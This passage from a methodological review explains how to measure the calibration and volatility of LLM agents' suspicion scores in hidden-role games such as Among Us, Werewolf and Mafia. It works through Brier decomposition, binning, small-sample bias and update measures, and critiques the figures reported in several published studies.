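The same caution applies to existing formulas for estimating uncertainty. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, derives error estimates for each term by assuming that the forecasts are independent. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) acknowledge that the uncertainty bands they propose for reliability diagrams in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* rest on a similar assumption.

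### Binning

An agent that answers only in tenths produces groups large enough to analyse, but more varied answers shrink the groups until the decomposition stops working. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every report is different and each group holds one player, so g is always 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, which makes every agent appear to discriminate perfectly, and reliability equals the whole Brier score.

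Researchers avoid this by sorting reports into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, but binning discards information. If the reports of 0.5 and 0.8 in the worked example shared a bin, resolution would fall from 0.0311 to 0.0178. The three terms would then add up to 0.216, although the Brier score would still be 0.203.

Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe explain the gap in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*. The formula should also include the variance of the reports within each bin, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. Here these corrections are +0.0108 and −0.0240, which bring the total back to 0.203. In their 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the sum of the three usual terms exceeded the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins.

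Bin placement can matter as much as the number of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that 9, 10 and 11 equal bins gave drastically different reliability diagrams for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger.

### Expected calibration error and small samples

The most common measure of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error. It is the average absolute gap between the mean report in a bin and the share of positive outcomes in that bin, weighted by the number of reports in the bin. In the worked example it is 0.3 × 0.167 + 0.2 × 0.133, or 0.077. It is easier to read than the reliability term because it is in the same units as the reports. However, it does not measure discrimination, so the cautious agent that always reports 1/3 gets a perfect score of zero.

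Both measures overstate miscalibration in small samples. Even if a suspicion of 0.2 is exactly right, the share of impostors among 30 such players will rarely be exactly 0.2, and every deviation counts as an error. Chance adds an average of q(1 − q)/60 to the reliability term for each group in the example. A perfectly calibrated agent making the same 60 reports would therefore have an average reliability term of (0.16 + 0.25 + 0.16)/60, or 0.0095. The measured value of 0.0119 is only slightly higher.

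In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and measured its expected calibration error on samples of 200 cases with 15 equal-width bins. The measure consistently showed large errors that did not exist, and this bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) adds that the overestimate can differ between models, which could change their ranking. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), each language model judged only 20 statements, so the study reported a pooled error of 0.16 instead of separate errors for each model. Pooling gives a steadier estimate but can hide differences between the models.

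Another option is to subtract the part of reliability that chance is likely to have added, using a correction by Ferro and Fricker that Siegert sets out. For a group of n reports with k impostors, the chance contribution is k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)), and the correction is the sum of these contributions divided by the total number of reports. In the worked example, the correction is 0.0107, which reduces reliability from 0.0119 to 0.0012. With the matching corrections, resolution falls to 0.0242 and uncertainty rises to 0.2260, so the total is still 0.203.

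Siegert tested the correction on 100 simulated data sets of 250 forecasts. The usual formulas overstated reliability and resolution by about 0.003 each. The corrected formulas understated reliability by 0.001 and resolution by 0.0003. The corrected terms vary slightly more from sample to sample and can be negative, which is impossible for the true values.

Roelofs and colleagues recommend giving bins equal numbers of cases rather than equal widths. They also propose increasing the number of bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. This method worked better than a bias-corrected estimator for miscalibrated models, but worse for perfectly calibrated ones. In tests on ten image classifiers, their measure picked the best recalibration method seven times, compared with three for the standard measure.

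Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid having to choose bins by using isotonic regression, which assumes that guilt does not become less common as suspicion rises. An algorithm sorts the reports by level of suspicion and merges neighbouring groups whenever the data break this rule. For example, if only 2 of the 18 players suspected at 0.5 had been guilty, their share would have been lower than that of the players suspected at 0.2. The algorithm would have merged the two groups and assigned all 48 players the same probability.

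In the actual example, the shares already rise from 0.2 to 0.333 to 0.667, so the algorithm changes nothing and reliability stays at 0.0119. Isotonic regression makes the result reproducible but does not remove the error from having only 60 reports.

### Observers who already know the roles

Impostors know who the other impostors are, so including their reports makes the score misleadingly good. Suppose that at an opening vote the five crewmates report 1/3 for everybody and the two impostors privately report every role correctly. The crewmates' Brier score is 0.222, but the pooled score for all 42 reports is 0.159. Pooled resolution is 0.045, higher than in the worked example, even though the crewmates' reports don't distinguish impostors from crewmates.

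*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled Brier score of 0.160 for beliefs that a separate program kept for six good players and three werewolves. With all players weighted equally, the score would have been 0.156 if the good players' beliefs had stayed at the opening base rate of 3/8 and the werewolves' beliefs had been perfect. Gao and colleagues warn that the werewolves' knowledge inflates the pooled figures. Seers in Werewolf, who secretly check other players' roles, also need separate treatment because some of their reports repeat the results of those checks.

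### The sum check on suspicions

When a crewmate knows how many impostors there are, its suspicions of the other players should add up to that number. Each suspicion is the probability that one player is an impostor, so the sum is the expected number of impostors. With two impostors among six other players, the six suspicions must add up to 2. A researcher can check this during a game without knowing anyone's role.

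A set of suspicions that fails the check is also less accurate than it could be. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, some set that obeys them would score better whatever the outcome. For the Brier score, the nearest set that obeys the rules is a better one.

Suppose a crewmate reports suspicions of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 3. Subtracting 1/6 from each brings the sum to 2 and lowers the Brier score by 1/36, or 0.028, no matter which two players are impostors. In general, the score falls by the square of the excess divided by 36, provided that every suspicion stays between 0 and 1. If the correction would push a suspicion outside that range, it has to stop at the limit and spread the remainder over the other players, which lowers the score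 by at least as much.

In the worked example, the average report is 0.41, so the suspicions reported by each of the ten crewmates add up to 2.46 on average. Correcting each crewmate's sum would lower the Brier score by at least 0.0059, about half of the measured reliability term. The bias-corrected estimate of 0.0012 is therefore too low. The bias correction allows for chance variation in the overall share of impostors, but the rules fix that share at 1/3, so an average report of 0.41 must be miscalibrated.

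SocialGrid's voting prompt makes this kind of error likely because it uses 0.5 to mean uncertainty. A crewmate that follows this literally and reports 0.5 for all six players has suspicions that add up to 3.

The expected sum stays at 2 when an impostor kills a crewmate. If the crew ejects a player and the game does not reveal that player's role, a crewmate's suspicions of the remaining players should add up to 2 minus the probability that the ejected player was an impostor. Recalibration can also change the sum, so the check needs repeating afterwards. For example, a crewmate that suspects one player at 0.8, one at 0.5 and four at 0.2 has a total of 2.1, but replacing these reports with the observed frequencies from the worked example lowers it to 1.8.

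An agent can pass the check and still be inaccurate, since the suspicions of a crewmate that is certain of the wrong two players also add up to 2. The check could still help explain why SocialGrid's crewmates gave impostors an average suspicion of 0.468. If that average held at an opening vote and the suspicions added up to 2, innocent players would have received an average suspicion of 0.266, which would mean the crewmates could tell impostors from innocent players to some extent. If the crewmates suspected everybody equally at 0.468, the suspicions would have added up to 2.81.

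## How well calibrated agents' suspicions have been found to be

Published results on calibration in hidden-role games range from almost perfect to worse than always reporting 0.5. *WOLF* and *Triadic Werewolf* grade suspicions of single statements. Mirakhor and *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) grade suspicions of players' roles, which are closer to what a trust score is about.

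| Study | What an agent reports | What counts as the truth |
|---|---|---|
| *WOLF* | Suspicion that a statement is deceptive | The speaker's own label |
| *Triadic Werewolf* | Whether a statement is deceptive, with a confidence | The speaker's own label |
| Mirakhor | Probability that each other player is an impostor | The role the game assigned |
| Karpov and colleagues | Each other player's exact role, with a confidence | The role the game assigned |

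### Suspicion of single statements

*WOLF* covers 100 games, each with four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. The paper does not name the language model that played them. After every public statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive, and each of the other living players gave it a suspicion score from 0 (full trust) to 1 (certain deception). The software blended each score with that player's earlier suspicions of the same speaker.

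The Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.29 across the four roles. An observer that always reported 0.5 would have done better than this in every role, with a score of 0.25. Speakers labelled 69.4% of their statements deceptive, so an observer that always reported 0.694 would have scored 0.694 × 0.306, or 0.21.

The paper also reports two measures of discrimination. The first, ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive statement drew more suspicion than a randomly chosen honest one. The observers scored 0.55 to 0.58, and guessing gives 0.5. The second, AUPRC, averages precision (the share of flagged statements that really are deceptive) over all possible thresholds for flagging. The observers scored 0.75 to 0.77, slightly above the 0.7 or so that random suspicions would score, which is the share of statements that were deceptive. *WOLF* takes the AUPRC as confirmation that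 suspicion can be turned into usable signals, but such a small gain is weak evidence for that.

The suspicions were also too low, averaging 0.52 when weighted by the number of statements from each role. Adding 0.17 to every report would correct this and lower the Brier score by 0.17², or 0.03. A typical score would then fall from 0.28 to 0.25, so more than half of its excess over 0.21 comes from suspicion that varied for reasons unrelated to the label.

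Several of the paper's figures conflict. It reports an overall accuracy of 0.52 for the observers, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall (the share of deceptive statements they flagged) of 0.48. But the same table lists 702 correct flags, 526 misses, 213 false alarms and 270 honest statements correctly passed, which give an accuracy of 0.57 (972 of 1,711), a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.57. By these counts, an observer that called every statement deceptive would have been right 72% of the time.

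The number of statements is also uncertain. It is 7,320 in the abstract, 324 in the table by role, and 710 in the table by type of deception. At the reported average of 32.4 statements per game, 100 games would produce 3,240 and ten games would produce 324, so some of the tables may cover only ten games. The share of deceptive statements is 72.5% in the table by role but 40% in the table by type. Whatever the true share, a constant forecast of 0.5 would beat the reported Brier scores.

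A deeper problem is that the labels barely distinguish werewolves from villagers. Villagers called 71% of their own statements deceptive, often because they had held something back, and werewolves called 76% of theirs deceptive. By the counts in the table by role, an observer who knew every role and reported 1 for each statement by a werewolf and 0 for every other statement would be wrong about 197 of 324 statements and have a Brier score of 0.61. The scores in *WOLF* are therefore very weak evidence of whether the agents could tell who the werewolves were.

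In *WOLF*, average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% at the end, while suspicion of villagers and the doctor stayed at 44% to 46%. The confidence intervals for werewolves and villagers did not overlap from the third round on. Observers also accused more often, flagging 35% of statements at first and 47% later. *WOLF* concludes that longer interaction makes liars easier to detect.

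This result may be unreliable. The paper puts the rise at 1.6 percentage points per round, so a ten-point rise would take about six rounds. The average game had only 3.4 nights, so the last rounds probably come from a minority of long games, which may differ from the rest. Other tables in the paper also conflict with the result. In one, the doctor has an average suspicion of 60.8%, the highest of any role. In another, villagers' suspicion of werewolves is 46% by the end of the game, lower than their suspicion of the seer or the doctor.

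*Triadic Werewolf* uses the same software and nearly the same protocol, but its labels follow the roles closely. Each of its 60 games had six villagers, two werewolves, a doctor and a jester, who wins only by being voted out. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B played 20 games each, with the same model filling all ten seats in a game. Across all 3,992 statements, werewolves labelled 97% of theirs deceptive and jesters 94%, compared with 28% for doctors and 3% for villagers. An observer who knew every role and reported 1 for werewolves and jesters and 0 for everyone else would have a Brier score of 0.06. Always reporting the base rate would give a score of 0.24.

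When an observer flagged a statement as deceptive, it also stated its confidence. The table shows how often these flags matched the speaker's label, with the number of flags in brackets.

| Stated confidence | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 0.27 (15) | none | none |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.24 (193) | 0.33 (46) | 0.39 (435) |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.53 (578) | 0.50 (1,778) | 0.62 (3,767) |
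| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.97 (782) | 0.90 (2,282) | 0.94 (1,276) |
| 0.95 and above | 1.00 (911) | 0.99 (725) | none |

Flags made with a confidence of 0.85 or more were right about as often as the observers claimed, or slightly more often. Flags between 0.70 and 0.85 were right only 50% to 62% of the time, which is below even the lowest confidence in that range. This matters most for Llama, which made 69% of its flags there. Using the midpoint of each range in place of the exact confidences gives an expected calibration error between 0.11 and 0.13 for all three models.

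*Triadic Werewolf* goes too far in suggesting that later software could treat highest-confidence flags from GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek as essentially ground truth. The same model wrote the statement, labelled it and judged it, so a hit means that two calls to one model agreed. Some of the flags also appear to come from werewolves, who know their partner's role. The table contains only flagged statements, so it leaves out every lie that an observer took for honesty.

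Recognising deception did not help much with identifying roles. DeepSeek-V3.1 also read the transcripts of 54 finished games as an outside judge and guessed the hidden roles. It correctly identified 84% of villagers but only 25% of jesters, the chance rate for four roles. Werewolves and jesters both lie and attract similar suspicion, so an observer can be nearly certain that a statement is deceptive without knowing whether voting the speaker out would win or lose the game.

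### Suspicion of players' roles

Mirakhor had the 21 models play 8,718 games of AmongUs-X, the text version of *Among Us* described earlier. In 1,920 of these games, one model played every role (self-play). In the other 6,798, one model played the crewmates and another played the impostors (cross-play). Each game had four or five crewmates and one or two impostors.

In each meeting, every agent stated the probability that each other player was an impostor, once before anyone spoke and again after the discussion, just before the vote. The protocol treats these probabilities as independent, so they do not have to add up to the number of impostors. The 11 open models also had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each player was the impostor. To get a probability from this question, Mirakhor divided the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word by the combined probability of "yes"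 and "no".

Mirakhor measured calibration by sorting the crewmates' reports from just before the vote into 15 equal-width bins and calculating the expected calibration error. In cross-play, the pooled error was only 0.009 for stated probabilities and 0.012 for the yes-or-no question. Individual models' errors on stated probabilities ranged from 0.005 to 0.018. Mirakhor concludes that the stated numbers faithfully represent what the agents believe.

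These errors are too small to accept as reported. The table that lists them gives the share of impostors among the judged players as 2.2% to 6.2%, depending on the model, but under the rules impostors always make up at least a fifth of the other living players at a meeting. The table also covers far too many reports. It has 4.2 million, about 620 per game, while a full meeting in the largest game produces only 30.

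One possible explanation is that the data contain many trivial entries, such as a suspicion of 0 for a player who could not have been an impostor. Such entries add no error but increase the count, so the base rate, the Brier score and the calibration error all shrink by the same factor. At the opening of a game, the average base rate over the four set-ups is about 0.30. Scaling the table's figures up to that base rate gives Brier scores from 0.15 to 0.24 and calibration errors from 0.07 to 0.17, with about 50 reports per game, or roughly two meetings' worth. This is a conjecture, but it fits the thesis's text, which gives a pooled Brier score of about 0.19 for cross-play, while the scores in the table are between 0.012 and 0.033.

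Mirakhor also compares the errors with a floor of about 0.022 for a constant predictor, which is the error an agent would get by always reporting 0 in data with a base rate of 2.2%. An agent that always reported the base rate would have a calibration error of 0, so an error below the floor is not evidence of good calibration.

The self-play results are more believable. Their pooled calibration error was 0.106 for stated probabilities and 0.273 for the yes-or-no question. Mirakhor writes that the self-play curve stays within 0.02 of the diagonal, but if it did, the error could not exceed 0.02. The thesis attributes the larger errors of individual models, up to 0.42 on the yes-or-no question, to small samples, but each model contributed up to 9,000 reports. With that many independent reports in 15 bins, chance would add less than 0.02 to the error. Dependence between reports would raise this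 figure, but hardly to 0.42.

Brier scores from the self-play games show where the agents had skill. The reference in this table is the score for always reporting the base rate when everyone is still alive.

| Crewmates and impostors | Mean Brier score | Reference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.129 | 0.188 | 0.31 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.117 | 0.160 | 0.27 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.251 | 0.240 | −0.05 |
| 5 and 2 | 0.224 | 0.222 | −0.01 |

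Crewmates clearly beat the base rate when there was one impostor, but not at all when there were two. The advantage with one impostor is probably larger than it looks, because each death or mistaken ejection raises the reference for later meetings. Mirakhor suggests that two impostors can cover for each other. Alternatively, crewmates may settle on a single suspect, which would leave an impostor unsuspected when there are two.

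Karpov and colleagues studied Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, with two Mafia members among seven players. After each public message, their software copies every living agent's conversation and questions the copy, so the questions and answers don't enter the history the agent acts on. To check whether the questioning affected the games, they ran 120 games with it and 120 without. The Mafia won 84 games with questioning and 89 without, a difference well within chance.

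The software asks each agent to name every other player's exact role and give a confidence in percent, and it accepts "unknown" as an answer. The researchers then examined the guesses that players outside the Mafia made with 80% to 100% confidence.

| Recordings | Games | Confident guesses | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in Russian | 30 | 722 | 89.6% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek, second batch | 10 | 743 | 85.6% | 57.7% |
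| GPT-4o mini | 74 | 8,714 | 86.5% | 49.0% |

In each batch, accuracy was 28 to 38 percentage points below confidence. An agent that always reported 89.6% and was right 61.4% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.32, compared with 0.25 if it had always reported 50%.

This is strong evidence of overconfidence about exact roles, but weaker evidence of overconfidence about trust. An agent that mistakes the doctor for an ordinary villager has named the wrong role but is right to trust that player. Karpov and colleagues do not report how often the confident guesses had the correct side, but that share must be at least as high as the accuracy in the table.

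In the opening round of the Russian-language games, agents answered "unknown" 91.6% of the time and correctly named only 1.5% of the Mafia members they judged. By the second round, they correctly named 62.5%. Agents overestimated how often other players suspected them. In 5,301 paired reports, they predicted suspicion 1,105 times, but the other players reported it only 420 times.

### Why the results differ

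Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they score. *Triadic Werewolf* and Karpov and colleagues both used DeepSeek models. In the first study, flags with a confidence of at least 0.85 were right about 92% of the time. In the second, guesses had a mean confidence of 89.6% but were right 61.4% of the time. The model versions and prompts differed, but the second study also asked a harder question. Observers had to name one role out of four, while those in the first study mostly needed to notice that a speaker was not an ordinary villager.

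Studies that score the same event can disagree if they derive their truth labels differently. An observer who knew every role would score 0.61 on the labels in *WOLF* and 0.06 on those in *Triadic Werewolf*. The labels alone cause this gap, which is far larger than any difference in Brier score between models in these studies.

Measured calibration also depends on the share of easy cases. Jesters in *Triadic Werewolf* try to look guilty, so many of the confident flags concern players who wanted to be flagged. In AmongUs-X, the software warns of contradictory claims and also marks a crime as confirmed if the agent witnessed it. A crewmate that receives such a marker can report a suspicion near 1 and nearly always be right. Many such cases lower the average calibration error without changing how the agent handles doubtful ones. The cross-play data may include trivial entries, which would be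 an extreme example.

Examining only confident reports can make an agent look more overconfident than it is across all its reports. Karpov and colleagues report accuracy only for confident guesses, and a noisy judge's most confident guesses usually include many in which noise raised the confidence. The error over all reports, including hesitant ones, could therefore be much smaller than the error they found. A developer who wants an agent to act only above some confidence threshold still needs the figure for confident guesses.

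Wording and format may account for part of the rest. In AmongUs-X self-play, the calibration error was more than twice as high for the yes-or-no question as for stated probabilities, though some of that gap may come from the closed models, which provided only stated probabilities. Stated probabilities also clustered at 0 and 1, while the yes-or-no question gave more values between 0.2 and 0.5. *WOLF* asked for suspicion on a scale from full trust to certain deception. An observer could easily have answered with its distrust of the speaker as a player. The study then scored that answer against a label that villagers attached to their own tactful omissions.

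The effect of discussion is harder to determine. Crewmates in AmongUs-X scored better than those in SocialGrid, who cannot talk. In AmongUs-X self-play, crewmates' suspicion of impostors rose during meetings for all 21 models, by an average of 0.005 to 0.167 depending on the model. Mirakhor does not report how suspicion of innocent players changed, so some of the rise could be general distrust. Removing the structured debate also made ejections less accurate. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.5% according to the text of the thesis, but from 40.2% to 33.3% according to its chart. Because the software also checks claims during meetings, none of these results separates the value of talking from that of a reliable fact-checker.

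Calibration varies between models even when the game stays the same. Average Brier scores in AmongUs-X self-play ranged from 0.143 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.239 for Llama 3.2 3B, and 17 of the 21 models scored below 0.202, the average of the four opening references. Size and price did not reliably predict the score. GPT-5.4 scored 0.176 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.155. The effect of the model is hard to isolate between studies because other conditions also differ. Karpov and colleagues warn that their own batches differ in prompts and settings and cannot support comparisons of reasoning quality. A fairer test would run the same models through the same game and score only the uninformed side. Gao and colleagues list scores of this kind as future work, to be taken at the moment of voting and compared with chance for each decision.

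*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, August 2026) suggests that good average calibration could hide serious errors when a model acts. Joshi tested models in a chess variant in which a player can secretly transfer the king's status to another piece and wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and stated how likely each of several enemy pieces was to be the royal one. The hidden fact is about a piece rather than another agent's loyalty, but the software records it the same way it records a role.

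Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces after giving each a probability above 0.5 of being royal, and only one was royal. Its Brier score over all captures was 0.1445, whereas assigning equal probability to every remaining enemy piece would have scored 0.0203. The high-confidence captures accounted for about 99% of that gap. Joshi found a weaker form of the same pattern in four other configurations, which used GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each had only 8 to 24 high-confidence captures.

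Part of the failure comes from looking only at captured pieces. Players capture exposed pieces, and an opponent is less likely to leave its royal piece exposed, so a captured piece was already less likely than the others to be royal. The equal-probability comparison does not account for this, but a well-calibrated model would, lowering its probability for an exposed piece before the capture. A crewmate faces a similar problem when it votes for the player it suspects most, since an impostor that plays well will try to direct that suspicion at someone else.

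## Trust volatility and what moves it

The Brier score does not depend on the order of an agent's reports. A crewmate whose suspicion of an impostor rises from 0.3 to 0.9 over five votes has the same score as one whose suspicion falls from 0.9 to 0.3 through the same values. Researchers studying how trust develops therefore also need a measure of change. The simplest is trust volatility, the mean absolute change from one report to the next. It does not depend on the direction of change, so it is also the same for both crewmates.

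### Volatility and its alternatives

Suppose four crewmates report their suspicion of the same impostor at each of five votes. One becomes steadily more suspicious, one goes back and forth, one changes its mind only at the last vote, and one never changes its mind.

| | Rising | Alternating | Late jump | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion at each vote | 0.3, 0.45, 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.45, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.3 throughout |
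| Volatility | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Sum of squared changes | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Net change ÷ path length | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Reversals | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trend slope per vote (least squares) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Mean absolute change in log-odds | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.415 | 0.394 | 0.490 |

Three of the crewmates have the same volatility, though one of them has a Brier score about half that of the other two.

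The sum of squared changes, or belief movement, gives more weight to large steps. A single step of 0.6 counts four times as much as four steps of 0.15 combined, so this measure distinguishes the late jump from the other series, but it does not distinguish the rising series from the alternating one.

Dividing the absolute net change in trust by the path length (the sum of all the absolute changes) separates steady movement in one direction from back-and-forth movement. The ratio is 1 when every change goes the same way and 0 when the agent's trust score ends where it began. It does not measure how large the changes were or whether they came gradually.

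Counting reversals also detects back-and-forth movement, but it treats a wobble from 0.50 to 0.51 and back the same as a swing from 0.1 to 0.9 and back. Reversals are also common by chance. In a series of independent random numbers, on average two-thirds of the numbers between the first and the last are turning points, and about 27% of five-number series reverse at every opportunity, as the alternating crewmate does. Ignoring small changes reduces the first problem. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, treat any change below a set threshold as no change before they compare directions.

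A trend slope keeps the sign of the change, so it distinguishes a crewmate that is catching on from one that is losing track. Its value depends on the fitting method. *WOLF* uses the Theil–Sen method, which takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. This limits the effect of outliers, but it would give the late jump a slope of zero because six of its ten pairs are flat. *WOLF* also fits the slope to suspicion averaged over many observers, so individual observers' suspicion could have risen and fallen without changing the slope.

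The change in log-odds measures how much evidence a change in suspicion requires. If suspicion is p, the odds of guilt are p/(1 − p), so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies them by 11. The two changes count almost equally toward volatility. Under Bayes' theorem, the change in log-odds equals the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the player is guilty than if the player is innocent.

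*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures this consistency with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between a model's actual changes in log-odds and the changes implied by the model's own likelihoods. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to agents' beliefs in games, with a separate likelihood model for each game. Because the coefficient is a correlation, it doesn't detect errors of scale. An agent whose log-odds always move half as far as they should would still get a perfect score of 1. Log-odds also become infinite when an agent reports 0 or 1, as SocialGrid's trust scale allows.

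### Whether lower volatility is better

The stuck crewmate has the lowest volatility in the table but the worst Brier score, which makes it a counterexample to the "lower is better" label on Shindo and colleagues' volatility chart.

A crewmate that learns something about players' roles has to change its suspicion scores. Suppose it starts with a suspicion of 1/3, the base rate, for each of six players and is certain of every role by the fifth vote, with everyone still alive. Its suspicion rises by 2/3 for each of the two impostors and falls by 1/3 for each of the four innocent players, so its volatility, averaged over the six players and the four intervals between votes, is at least 0.111. A crewmate that learns nothing and keeps reporting 1/3 has a volatility of zero.

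Research on human forecasters gives the claim some support. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the less skilled tended to make infrequent, large ones or re-enter their earlier forecast.

Their measure of update size leaves out re-entered forecasts, while volatility counts them as changes of zero. In their example, a forecaster reports 25%, 25% again, 45% and then 9%. The mean update is 28 percentage points, but the volatility formula would give 18.7. An agent can therefore lower its volatility by repeating its forecasts, a habit that was associated with poor accuracy in people.

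Atanasov and colleagues also found that forecasters who made small updates owed their advantage to better first forecasts. Crewmates are unlikely to have a similar advantage, because none of them can do better than the base rate at the beginning of a game. But the study offers some evidence that update size itself matters, since training in forecasting improved accuracy partly by changing the size of updates.

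Language models may adjust their probabilities too little in response to news. Yuan and colleagues paired 203 forecasting questions with news articles, which gave 1,613 cases, and compared each model's change in probability with the change in a crowd forecast. The models tended to move less than the crowd. They were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each saw a single article, whereas the crowd could draw on everything published since the question opened. Some of the shortfall may therefore have been reasonable caution.

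Forecasters can also keep volatility low by only partly updating their forecasts. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) models a forecaster who dislikes large revisions and compromises between the best available forecast and the previous one. The resulting series is smooth but miscalibrated.

More movement in a score doesn't mean the score is better. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked two versions of a forecasting agent as they researched the same 229 questions. One version's mean Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160. The other's confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

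How much an agent's trust score should move depends on the evidence the agent receives, and Bayesian theory limits how much movement is reasonable on average. Before comparing an agent with that limit, a researcher needs to know how much of the movement comes from evidence. Some may come from variation in the agent's answers, and some from how the study collects them.

### Movement from evidence

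In *WOLF*, average suspicion of the seer fell from 57.2% before the seer revealed the results of its checks to 48.5% afterwards, which looks like a response to new information. Average suspicion of the doctor was 62.1% when the doctor's protection failed and 54.3% when it succeeded.

The doctor's result is harder to interpret because the other players do not know who the doctor is, and a failed protection looks to them like any other night on which somebody died. They may have become more suspicious of everyone, but *WOLF* lacks the matching figures for the other roles needed to check this.

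A cleaner test would replay the same moment with and without the event. The two replays would still differ somewhat by chance, so the researcher would need to know how much reports vary between identical replays.

### Elicitation noise

Elicitation noise is variation in the reported number when the same question is repeated with the same evidence. Suppose a crewmate's belief stays fixed, but each report contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two reports then has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.141, and a mean absolute value of √(2/π) times that, or about 0.113.

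This crewmate's beliefs never change, but its volatility is about 0.11, the same as the minimum for the crewmate that worked out every role. The noise adds only 0.01 to its expected Brier score, so volatility is far more sensitive to noise than accuracy is. Scores drawn independently at random from 0 to 1 would have a volatility of 1/3, about the same as that of SocialGrid's crewmates.

Volatility also depends on the number of reports. If the rising crewmate had made nine evenly spaced reports on its way from 0.3 to 0.9, its volatility would have been 0.075 instead of 0.15. A study that questions its agents more often will therefore find lower volatility in agents that follow the evidence, but not in agents whose reports are independent noise.

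A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) attributes this variation to small differences in computer arithmetic and to unannounced model updates. It recommends repeating the same prompt and, as a separate test, rewording it.

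Noise varies widely between models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran about 1,270 exam questions three times on 13 models. Four of the models gave exactly the same probabilities each time. For another, JEV, the probability of the chosen answer differed by about 0.015 on average between runs, which corresponds to normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.013.

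In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models reconsidered their answers to exam questions on their own. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. These rates don't measure only random variation, because a request to reconsider may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Exam questions are also short, and an agent that reasons at length about a whole match has more opportunity to reach a different answer.

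### What replays of Werewolf games show

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the noise in trust scores. DeepSeek agents played 30 seven-player games of Werewolf and rated one another's reliability from 1 to 10 each day. The researchers saved each game at the start of every day, then replayed the day with one speaker's messages reworded. They also ran control replays without rewording.

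In the controls, ratings differed from those in the original game by 0.62 points on average. The scale spans nine points, so this equals 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The 0.62 reflects more than elicitation noise, because the control repeats much more than the rating question. From the chosen speaker's first message onward, the agents generate a new discussion, vote and night, and then the next set of ratings. A replay may therefore contain different accusations or a different death, and a seer may check a different player. Between 14% and 16% of the other players' votes changed in the controls. Repeating only the rating question would probably have changed the ratings less.

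The changes were also very uneven. In the politeness experiment, about 30% of ratings changed in the controls, and 10% changed by two points or more. If all ratings were whole numbers, one-point changes contributed only 0.20 of the 0.62-point average change, so the larger changes must have averaged about 4.2 points.

The way the software forms ratings naturally produces jumps of that size. A player on the village side decides which camp another player belongs to and states a confidence c. The rating is c if it thinks the other player is a villager and 11 − c if it suspects a werewolf. An agent that is 8 out of 10 confident that another player is a villager gives a rating of 8, but if it changes its verdict and keeps the same confidence, the rating drops to 3. Much of the drift could therefore come from a few reversed verdicts, and normally distributed noise would describe such drift poorly.

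Without the controls, the 0.62 points would have looked like an effect of wording, but rewording added no more than 0.01 points to the drift. Li and colleagues conclude that neither politeness nor range of vocabulary and syntax changes how much other agents trust a speaker.

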